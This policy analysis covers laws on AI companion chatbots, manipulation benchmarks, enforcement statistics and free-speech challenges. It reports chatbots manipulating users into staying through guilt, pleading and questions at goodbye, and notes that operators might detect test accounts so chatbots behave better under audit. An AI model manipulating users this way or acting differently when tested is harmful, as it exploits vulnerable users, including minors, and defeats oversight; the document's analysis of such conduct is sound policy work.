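| 1. Warm | Allowed | Probably barred | Allowed |
| 2. Curious | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| 3. Lonely | Barred | Barred | Probably barred |
| 4. Coercive | Probably barred | Probably barred | Barred |

New York treats the warm reply most harshly because "I enjoyed" suggests that the chatbot has human emotions. An operator might replace it with "Come back whenever you need a friend", but Washington lists prompting a minor to return for companionship as a manipulative engagement technique. "Good night, sleep well" would satisfy all three laws, so a compliant goodbye is easy to write even though the laws differ on friendlier ones.

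The curious reply exposes the largest gap because it uses the tactic that kept people talking longest in De Freitas's experiments. In Washington, a prosecutor would have to argue that a question about a story discourages users from taking a break. New York bans emotional appeals, but this reply appeals to curiosity. China's exit rule fits best if a typed "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. If only a button or a fixed keyword counts, the reply is probably lawful there too.

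The coercive reply fits the US lists poorly because legislators seem to have had in mind a companion that begs the user to stay. The reply doesn't simulate loneliness or guilt, so an official in Washington would have to rely on the item about discouraging breaks or on the general definition. In New York, an order to stay arguably implies the role of an authority figure, which the law bars.

If the user were a 40-year-old who had passed an age check, replies 2 to 4 would break neither state's design rules. China's exit rule would still apply.

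Washington's law leaves operators to work out how closely a chatbot's behavior may resemble the manipulative techniques it prohibits. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) recommends safeguards that cover more than the techniques listed in the law. The law firm is particularly concerned about long conversations, in which a chatbot may use a borderline technique repeatedly. Asking "want to see how the story ends?" once is harmless, but asking it each of the five times a user says goodnight looks like a deliberate way to keep them talking.

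### How benchmarks score manipulation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring a model's replies. To measure manipulation, researchers write prompts that might provoke it, collect the replies, and have people or another language model label each one according to written definitions. The score is the share of replies with a given label.

For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 660 prompts, 110 for each of six kinds of dark pattern. One kind is "user retention", in which a chatbot untruthfully tries to create a sense of friendship. They tested 14 models and used three other language models to label the replies. About 48% of replies contained a dark pattern. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate of user retention, at 97%.

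The team chose the prompts to provoke manipulative behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that almost all of that model's ordinary conversations were manipulative. A benchmark can rank models or reveal a weakness, but it can't measure how many users encounter the behaviour in daily use.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests companionship specifically, using 368 prompts that cover 31 behaviours drawn from users' posts about emotional relationships with chatbots. It distinguishes replies that reinforce companionship from those that maintain boundaries, for example by pointing out that the chatbot is not human or suggesting that the user talk to someone else. All four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

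A regulator couldn't simply adopt either score as a legal limit. Many replies that reinforce companionship are lawful and welcome, especially to an adult who has chosen a companion app. Both benchmarks also test how general-purpose models reply to single prompts. A companion app adds a persona, stored memories and its own method of selecting replies, and pressure may appear only after weeks of conversation.

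De Freitas's audit of farewells is a better model for enforcement because it tested finished apps. An official could adapt it to Washington's list by opening accounts as a minor and trying to say goodbye, use the app less and delete the account. Posing as a minor should be fairly simple in New York, because the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lets an operator accept a user's word that they are a child, though not that they are an adult.

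Test accounts are new, so they can't show how a chatbot uses a year of memories about a user. An operator might also recognise them and make the chatbot behave better, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to emit less during emissions tests. Officials can guard against both problems by comparing their results with a random sample of real conversations from the operator's records, with names removed.

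### How many conversations are enough?

The audit collected 200 replies per app, and the coders found manipulation in 13.5% of Chai's and 26.5% of Character.AI's. With samples of that size, the true rate is probably between 9% and 19% for Chai and between about 21% and 33% for Character.AI. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the apps is unlikely to be luck.

If a test of *n* replies finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Flourish had none in 200 replies, so its true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an app whose users say goodbye 100,000 times a day would send 1,500 manipulative replies daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no violations.

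Labelling mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative. An automated grader catches 90% of those, or 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 innocent ones, or 49. It reports 67 violations, of which almost three-quarters are false alarms. Officials who know the grader's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

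Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%, which is the correct rate. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 6%, the same 67 flags imply a true rate of only 0.8%. A defendant's lawyer would certainly raise this. The remedy is to use the grader to find suspicious replies and have people read each one before it is used as evidence.

Model updates make test evidence out of date. An operator accused over replies from March can say that it replaced the model in April. To tell reliably whether an update has doubled the violation rate from 2% to 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 replies from each version. Software can collect that many, but Meta developed 15 versions of its characters in about 16 months, and companies running A/B tests show different versions to different users on the same day. Officials therefore need dated records of which version each user received, because a test alone proves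 little beyond what the chatbot wrote to the tester that day.

How much evidence a case needs depends on the law. New York's main prohibition has no exception for careful operators, so a single clear transcript may prove a violation. Washington requires only reasonable measures, and because no filter catches everything, one transcript may not be enough. A prosecutor there would want to show that failures were frequent, that the operator knew or should have known about them, and that it did too little to prevent them.

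### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado has come closest to specifying what an operator's own tests should cover. Its Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence in conversations with minors. The act doesn't require detailed regulations, but the Colorado Attorney General decided to write some to clarify the duties, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

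In a draft of August 11, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) lists what officials would consider when deciding whether an operator's measures were reasonable:

- whether it periodically tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors;
- whether the safeguards still worked after model updates and new features;
- whether it monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports;
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

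The scenarios include a chatbot that claims to be human, asks a child to keep conversations secret, or presents itself as the only one who understands the child. In another, the chatbot expresses "loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement". An operator can test for this last behavior with a few hundred scripted goodbyes, repeated after each update.

Colorado's act bans rewards at unpredictable intervals if the operator intends them to increase a minor's engagement. The draft would make that intent easier to prove by letting officials consider whether a reward lengthens sessions or brings minors back more often. Badges, login streaks and features that unlock with heavier use count as rewards. The draft would also have memory and training on minors' data switched off by default.

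The draft sets no minimum number of tests and no acceptable failure rate. An operator could run 50 scenarios, see no failures, and still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. In its annual report, the operator would have to count sexual content shown to minors and explain how often its suicide referrals were accurate, but for emotional dependence it would only have to describe its methods in general terms. Officials could demand the underlying records within 30 days, and for emotional dependence that power matters more than the report. The August text also mistakenly requires a report on the whole of 2027 by July 1, 2027.

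The attorney general circulated a revised draft on October 6. A covering letter said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that this promise isn't binding. It wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply, or else a right to correct mistakes before facing penalties.

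The promise should also worry people on the other side. If a chatbot learned to plead during training without anyone asking for it, the violation is unintentional, and early enforcement may overlook it. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that some parents already consider the act too weak, object to the words "reasonable measures" and want legislators to strengthen it in 2027. The draft rules address part of this complaint by describing what a reasonable operator does, but only if officials are willing to call an untested product unreasonable.

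### Does breaking the rules pay?

An app that charges $10 a month and reduces the share of subscribers who cancel each month from 20% to 16% earns $12.50 more from the average subscriber, or $1.25 million more from 100,000 subscribers. If the app achieved this with replies that break the law, a purely commercial operator would compare the gain with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

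| Penalty | Assumption | Expected cost | Does the violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $5 million | 10% chance | $500,000 | Yes |
| $1,000 to each user who claims | 2% of the 100,000 subscribers succeed | $2 million | No |
| Repayment of the whole gain | 10% chance | $125,000 | Yes |
| China's highest fine, about $30,000 | Certain | $30,000 | Yes |

The $5 million fine deters this operator only if the chance of paying it is above 25%, while the $1,000 claims deter it if 1.25% of subscribers bring them. A fixed sum per violation can therefore matter more than a high maximum fine. But expecting 2% of subscribers to claim may be optimistic. In Oregon and California, users must show that they were injured, and terms of service that force customers into individual arbitration would discourage many from claiming.

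Repayment alone never deters an operator that expects to avoid enforcement most of the time, because the operator can lose only what it gained. New York's law adds civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so 50 violations at the maximum would equal the whole gain in the example. KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Colorado's bill set a penalty of $1,000 per occurrence, so officials there would have needed 1,250 occurrences to reach the same total.

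China's fines are tiny, but regulators there can also suspend a service. If 100,000 subscribers each pay $10 a month, the operator takes in $1 million a month, so a suspension of about five and a half weeks would cancel the gain. A ban on new registrations, or removal from the app stores, would also hurt the operator.

The $1.25 million is revenue, and if computing costs $4 per subscriber per month, the extra profit is $750,000. Nobody has published evidence that pleading reduces churn by this much. Pleading might even increase churn, since guilt and restraint tactics made people in De Freitas's third experiment more inclined to quit.

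The US design rules also protect mainly minors. If 10,000 of the 100,000 subscribers are under 18, the operator gains $125,000 from them and $1.125 million from adults. Even a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, which amounts to an expected loss of $500,000, then outweighs the gain from minors. The operator would probably make the chatbot safe for children but let it keep pleading with adults.

### Enforcement so far

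By early December 2026, no official appears to have announced a lawsuit or penalty under any of the new companion-chatbot statutes, and no court appears to have ruled on a private claim under California's SB 243. The main reason is timing, since Tobey and colleagues list only three of the twelve states' laws as in effect on September 1. Operators can also satisfy the notice rules in New York's and California's laws with a line of text. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how the design rules will work.

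States that wanted to act sooner have used older laws, as eight did when they sued OpenAI in October. They have reason to keep using those laws, which cover adults and conduct from before 2027.

New York has prepared for enforcement more thoroughly than most. The attorney general must run a website for complaints about chatbots, and can sue an operator that is "about to" break the law, before a child is harmed. An operator can't use its terms of service to escape liability. Courts must hold related companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid paying, which could matter in an industry where a firm only days old can buy Character.AI. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the penalties could include shutting down a chatbot. The attorney general's office also helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition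 on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), so it would have little ground to object that the wording is unenforceable.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC. Writing for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying rules from social media that did not work there. She objects to vague definitions of harm, age checks for everyone, time limits, and talk of "addiction", and warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat.

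She has a point about addiction. The trials found no average decline in mental health over a month, and heavy use alone doesn't show that someone has lost control. Sycophancy is a less convincing example, because a three-week randomised trial found that flattering chatbots made human company seem less satisfying. That is a reason to test for flattery, but an operator still wouldn't know how much praise New York allows when a child has finished a difficult essay. The attorney general could answer many such questions by publishing examples. The law lets the office issue regulations, and Colorado's draft shows what they might look like.

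Critics also say that broad definitions will burden useful products. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), by the managing director of a privacy professionals' association, predicts that ordinary companies will fall under Washington State's law when their customer service chatbots become chatty enough to build brand loyalty. BakerHostetler advises makers of functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from forming a continuing relationship with the chatbot. A company might therefore stop its homework assistant from remembering a pupil's weak spots to reduce its legal risk.

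Supporters reply that narrow definitions leave out the products many teenagers use. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules so that some of their key products are exempt. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, defended it against opposition from business groups by pointing to the death of Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. His example supports covering general assistants, but it doesn't show that all twelve of New York's restrictions make sense for them. A legislature could apply the rules on self-harm, secrecy and guilt to every chatbot, and apply the ban on memory only to products that simulate a relationship.

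The objection to universal age checks is harder to answer. An operator can't treat children differently without some way of telling which users are children, and every method makes mistakes. If a check wrongly classes 3% of adults as minors, an app with a million adult users will give 30,000 of them a child's version or ask them for more proof. Adults may be especially reluctant to identify themselves to an app that stores their sexual fantasies or thoughts about leaving a spouse.

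Legislators have tried to limit the privacy risks of age checks. New York requires operators to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and normally to delete the data as soon as the check is over. Colorado's draft accepts cryptographic proofs, which can confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else. But it also expects operators to watch conversations for signs that a user is a minor, such as repeated talk of school, which requires some surveillance of everyone's chats.

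ITIF would instead let parents mark a child's device with a flag that apps must respect. Adults would not have to prove anything, and parents could use controls to set time limits or turn off notifications. This resembles California's system of age signals from devices, but a 13-year-old whose parents do nothing would get the adult version of a companion app under ITIF's plan and the restricted version under California's.

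## Do the state laws survive free-speech and federal challenges?

A company that challenges a state law can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the law while the case continues. To get one, the company has to show that it will probably win. Operators mainly argue that the companion-chatbot laws violate freedom of speech and that the federal government should set the rules for AI.

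No lawsuit against any of these laws was publicly known by early December 2026, but one could come soon. Most of the laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok, often sues a few weeks before a law applies. It challenged Virginia's limits on teenagers' use of social media about six weeks before they were due to start. On November 13, 2026, it sued New York over mental health warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Until courts rule on these laws, their rulings on social media, pornography and video games are the best guide to what they will do.

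### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops federal and state governments from restricting freedom of speech. It protects companies as well as people, and it covers novels, films and video games. It also protects people who want to read or hear speech. A chatbot has no rights of its own, so a free-speech claim has to come from the operator, the user who wrote the character, or the user who reads its replies.

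In Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had done in challenging a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the similarity mattered. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool.

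The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech" because no human intention lies behind them. Conway did not go that far, and she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that her doubts were plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and a court can only ask who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled before any appeals court considered the question.

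Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had not definitively answered the question. The next ruling may come from a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

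Goldman is probably right that the chatbot's words are protected speech. Users read "I missed you" for its meaning, and courts already protect video-game dialogue that changes with what the player does. States have a better argument for regulating how an operator selects replies. Barrett suggested that an algorithm might get less protection if it automatically shows people whatever it predicts they will like. Chai's published method looks a lot like that, since it sends the reply with the highest predicted engagement.

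An operator's defence against a manipulation claim can conflict with its free-speech defence. A company accused of manipulation would like to say that nobody told the chatbot to plead with users and that the behaviour emerged from training. But for a free-speech defence it would rather say that its staff deliberately created a tender character, because that makes the persona look more like a novel. Saying so also helps a regulator prove what the company intended.

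### Three tests for a law that affects speech

States can regulate protected speech if they have a good enough reason. How good it has to be depends on the kind of rule.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | The state requires a company to disclose facts about its product | The notice is purely factual and uncontroversial, is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and is not unduly burdensome |
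| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule burdens speech whatever its message | The rule serves an important interest and burdens little more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the speech says | The rule serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would work |

A ban on notifications after midnight applies regardless of their content, but a ban on a chatbot telling a child "I'll be lonely without you" depends on the message. A court that regards the chatbot's reply as speech would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive.

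### Notices and warnings

The Zauderer test takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact. In 2018 it refused to apply this lenient test to a California law requiring pregnancy centres to display a notice about abortion services, because abortion is a controversial subject.

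Health warnings have done badly under this test. In 2024, a federal appeals court kept a block on warnings that Texas wanted pornography sites to display, because it found their claims about the effects of pornography too contentious. In November 2025, a judge suspended a Colorado law's requirement that social media companies tell minors about health effects. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. NetChoice calls the subject "highly controversial" in its complaint against Minnesota's warnings, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). Bilyk (2026) reports in *No 1st Amend exception for CA* that a similar lawsuit against California's warnings followed in October.

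A required notice that says "You are talking to an AI" is much easier to defend, because it is true and nobody disputes it. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that California's SB 243 could impose repeated pop-ups on tutoring and customer service tools, and that a 2018 state law already stops bots from misleading people about what they are. Those objections support an argument that the notice is unduly burdensome, but showing a line of text every three hours is a light burden.

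Other required messages are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. California's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to the health warnings that courts have blocked. The Zauderer test may not cover a reminder to take a break, because the reminder gives advice rather than a fact about the product. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the app to show how long the user has been chatting.

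### Claims to be human

The First Amendment protects some false statements. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. FIRE argues, in discussing a New York bill on misleading chatbot output, that the government may not punish expression just because officials think it misleading. But the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and a state can argue that a chatbot that says "I'm human" is making a false claim about its operator's product.

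That argument is much weaker for role-play, which Washington State's rule does not exempt. A rule limited to sincere questions would be safer in court.

### Feeds, time limits and default settings

Laws against addictive social media feeds raise similar questions to laws on engagement optimisation. California bars platforms from showing minors such feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly refused to suspend that law. The judges thought some feeds might express a company's views while others only respond to what users do, so NetChoice, which challenged the law, could not show that it was invalid as a whole. The court did suspend a requirement to hide the number of "likes" on posts by default, because it considered that rule content-based.

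Platforms have since sued individually, so that courts can examine how their own feeds work. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* describes three complaints in which the companies argue that the law, as applied to them, is a content-based restriction. An operator could bring the same kind of case against a chatbot law, but it would then have to explain in court how it chooses replies, which might hurt its business more than complying.

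Arkansas banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can cause certain harms. A federal judge in Arkansas suspended the ban in December 2025, finding that it covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Legislators who ban harmful effects in general terms, rather than naming the features they object to, risk the same result.

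A court also suspended Virginia's time limit on social media use by minors on February 27, 2026, as DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) reports. The law would have limited under-16s to an hour a day on each service unless a parent chose otherwise. The state argued that this was a reasonable restriction on the time, place and manner of speech, meant to protect children from "the addictive features" of the platforms, according to *Virginia PI Opinion Granted* (2026). The default time limits in California's Adam's Law have the same weakness. A rule that switches off a chatbot's memory is easier to defend because it doesn't limit how long a child can talk, although New York's version applies specifically to health and personal information.

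### Age checks

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep sexually explicit material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. Two months later, it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) reports.

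Lower courts disagree about how far this goes beyond pornography. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court for part of the Midwest and South, sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors on social media. In *Netchoice stories*, a collection of posts by Mike Masnick and Gellis, Masnick complains that the majority relied on selected horror stories about social media's effects on children. The same month, a judge in Nebraska suspended the state's age verification and parental consent requirements for social media but let it require a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

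An age check for sexual roleplay closely resembles the age check in the Texas case. Georgia's chatbot law has a good chance of surviving a challenge because it ties age estimation to that kind of content. New York requires an age check before a chatbot may flatter an adult or offer them an opinion. A court could find that this burdens adults far more than the law's aim justifies, since flattery and opinions are not obscene even for children.

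### Bans on simulated emotion

The closest Supreme Court precedent for these bans is a 2011 decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that a state cannot create a new category of speech that children may not receive just because legislators consider it harmful. California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm.

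States would struggle to meet that standard for rules on simulated affection. The month-long trials found more attachment but no average decline in mental health, and they tested only adults. The farewell experiments are better evidence for a narrow rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes, and the state can argue that a child who says goodbye has already chosen to leave.

NetChoice (2026) made the industry's case against Connecticut's bill, arguing that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection as a newspaper's, so a state may not decide what the chatbot says to a teenager. The bill was meant to keep minors away from companions foreseeably capable of putting validation of users' beliefs above factual accuracy. NetChoice objected that officials would then have to decide what is accurate in conversations about religion or personal values. It also called the phrase "capable of" unconstitutionally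 vague, because almost any advanced chatbot can produce almost any sentence. The same objection could be made to New York's bans on "flattery" and "emotional appeals".

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, similarly argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may say. This concern is serious because a law that stops a chatbot from expressing sympathy could serve as a model for one that stops it from criticising a governor.

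The states' best reply is that they are regulating a sales technique. Unlike a novel with a pleading lover, a companion app can detect when a particular user wants to leave and respond at that moment, and the company earns money if the user stays. States have long restricted high-pressure selling, even though it is done through speech. On this view, Oregon's rule against making users feel guilty for leaving should survive even if New York's ban on claiming any human emotion does not.

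A court may also be more willing to restrict AI output when the victim is easy to identify. In September 2026, a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people, finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The victim is less obvious when a teenager enjoys hearing a chatbot say "I missed you".

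A ban that also covered adults would almost certainly fail, because adults have a right to read romantic fiction and many subscribers have asked for the romantic messages they receive. A state would do better to regulate the messages a chatbot sends after an adult asks to cancel. Those messages are part of a sale, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on commercial speech.

### Which rules are most exposed?

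This ranking runs from the safest kind of rule to the one most likely to fail. It is a prediction.

| Rule | Likely test | Risk of failing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Zauderer | Low | The fact is undisputed and the notice is short |
| Ban on claiming to be human | Commercial speech rules, or strict scrutiny for fiction | Low to medium | Safe for sincere questions, weak for role-play |
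| Default settings for minors | Intermediate, or strict if the setting depends on content | Medium | Courts have upheld limits on feeds but blocked time limits |
| Age assurance | Intermediate or strict | Medium to high | Strong for sexual content, disputed for anything else |
| Ban on simulated emotion towards minors | Strict | High | The ban depends on the message, and evidence about minors is thin |
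| The same ban for adults | Strict | Very high | Adults may choose the fiction |

A court can block part of a law and leave the rest in force. If a judge suspended New York's ban on flattery, the state could still enforce its rule against encouraging self-harm, as long as the rest of the law works without the ban.

Some developers want the First Amendment to cover training itself. xAI argued in a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination that developing an AI model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts accepted that, states would need a strong justification even for a rule against training a chatbot to maximise a child's time in the app.

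### The executive order against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to NetChoice's testimony, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over burdensome AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws that conflict with federal policy. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Levy reports that Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

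Neither the order nor the FTC's resulting July 2026 proposal cancels any state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law, but a president cannot preempt state law by decree. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution.

The order's exception for child safety is narrow. The order directed White House advisers to recommend legislation that would override state AI laws, but barred them from proposing to override lawful protections for children. It placed no such limit on the task force. The exception also does little to preserve rules that protect adults, such as New York's notice requirement.

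The task force could argue that state laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. NetChoice made a similar claim about Virginia's law, saying it would regulate what Virginians do outside the state. This argument is hard to win. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. A state that does not favour its own companies has wide freedom to set standards for what businesses sell there.

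### Chatbot bills in Congress

Congress has the clearest power to displace the state laws, but it does not appear to have passed a chatbot law by early December 2026. The bills it has considered include these:

- **The GUARD Act.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.
- **The SAFE KIDS Act.** Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it in June 2026. It would create a federal framework for chatbot providers covering children's safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
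- **The Kim–Husted bill.** News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July that it would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children.

In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, including protections against chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers would have to agree on one text, including its effect on state law.

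How far a federal law overrides state laws could matter more than the protections it contains. Suppose a federal law required an AI notice to minors every three hours. If it set only a minimum, Washington State could keep its hourly notice. If it overrode differing state rules on the same subject, Washington would lose the hourly notice. If it overrode every state law that "relates to" chatbots and children, it could also remove Oregon's ban on making children feel guilty for leaving, even if the federal law put nothing in its place. House drafts of child-safety bills from December 2025 used this broad "relates to" language.

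Broader AI bills could have the same effect. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But as of December 4, the three leading proposals on advanced AI would all leave stronger state laws in place (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

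The industry's best argument for a single national law is that state laws contradict each other in ways that are hard to program a chatbot to follow. Even a warm goodbye to a teenager may be lawful in Washington State but not in New York. NetChoice points out that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot pay lawyers to track such differences. A national law would also protect children in states that have passed no law of their own.

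NetChoice adds that states don't need special rules because consumer protection law already covers harmful AI. That is true of false claims about a product, but much less true of a persona that makes a user feel guilty. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the industry's position on free speech, because if a persona's replies have the same protection as a newspaper, general consumer law often won't be able to restrict them either.

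States can answer that Congress has had years to act, and that overriding state laws without strong federal rules would leave children less protected than they are now. An operator that finds the differences between state laws unmanageable can follow the strictest rules everywhere. The differences also have some value, because regulators will be able to compare results under Washington's hourly notices, California's default settings and New York's bans.
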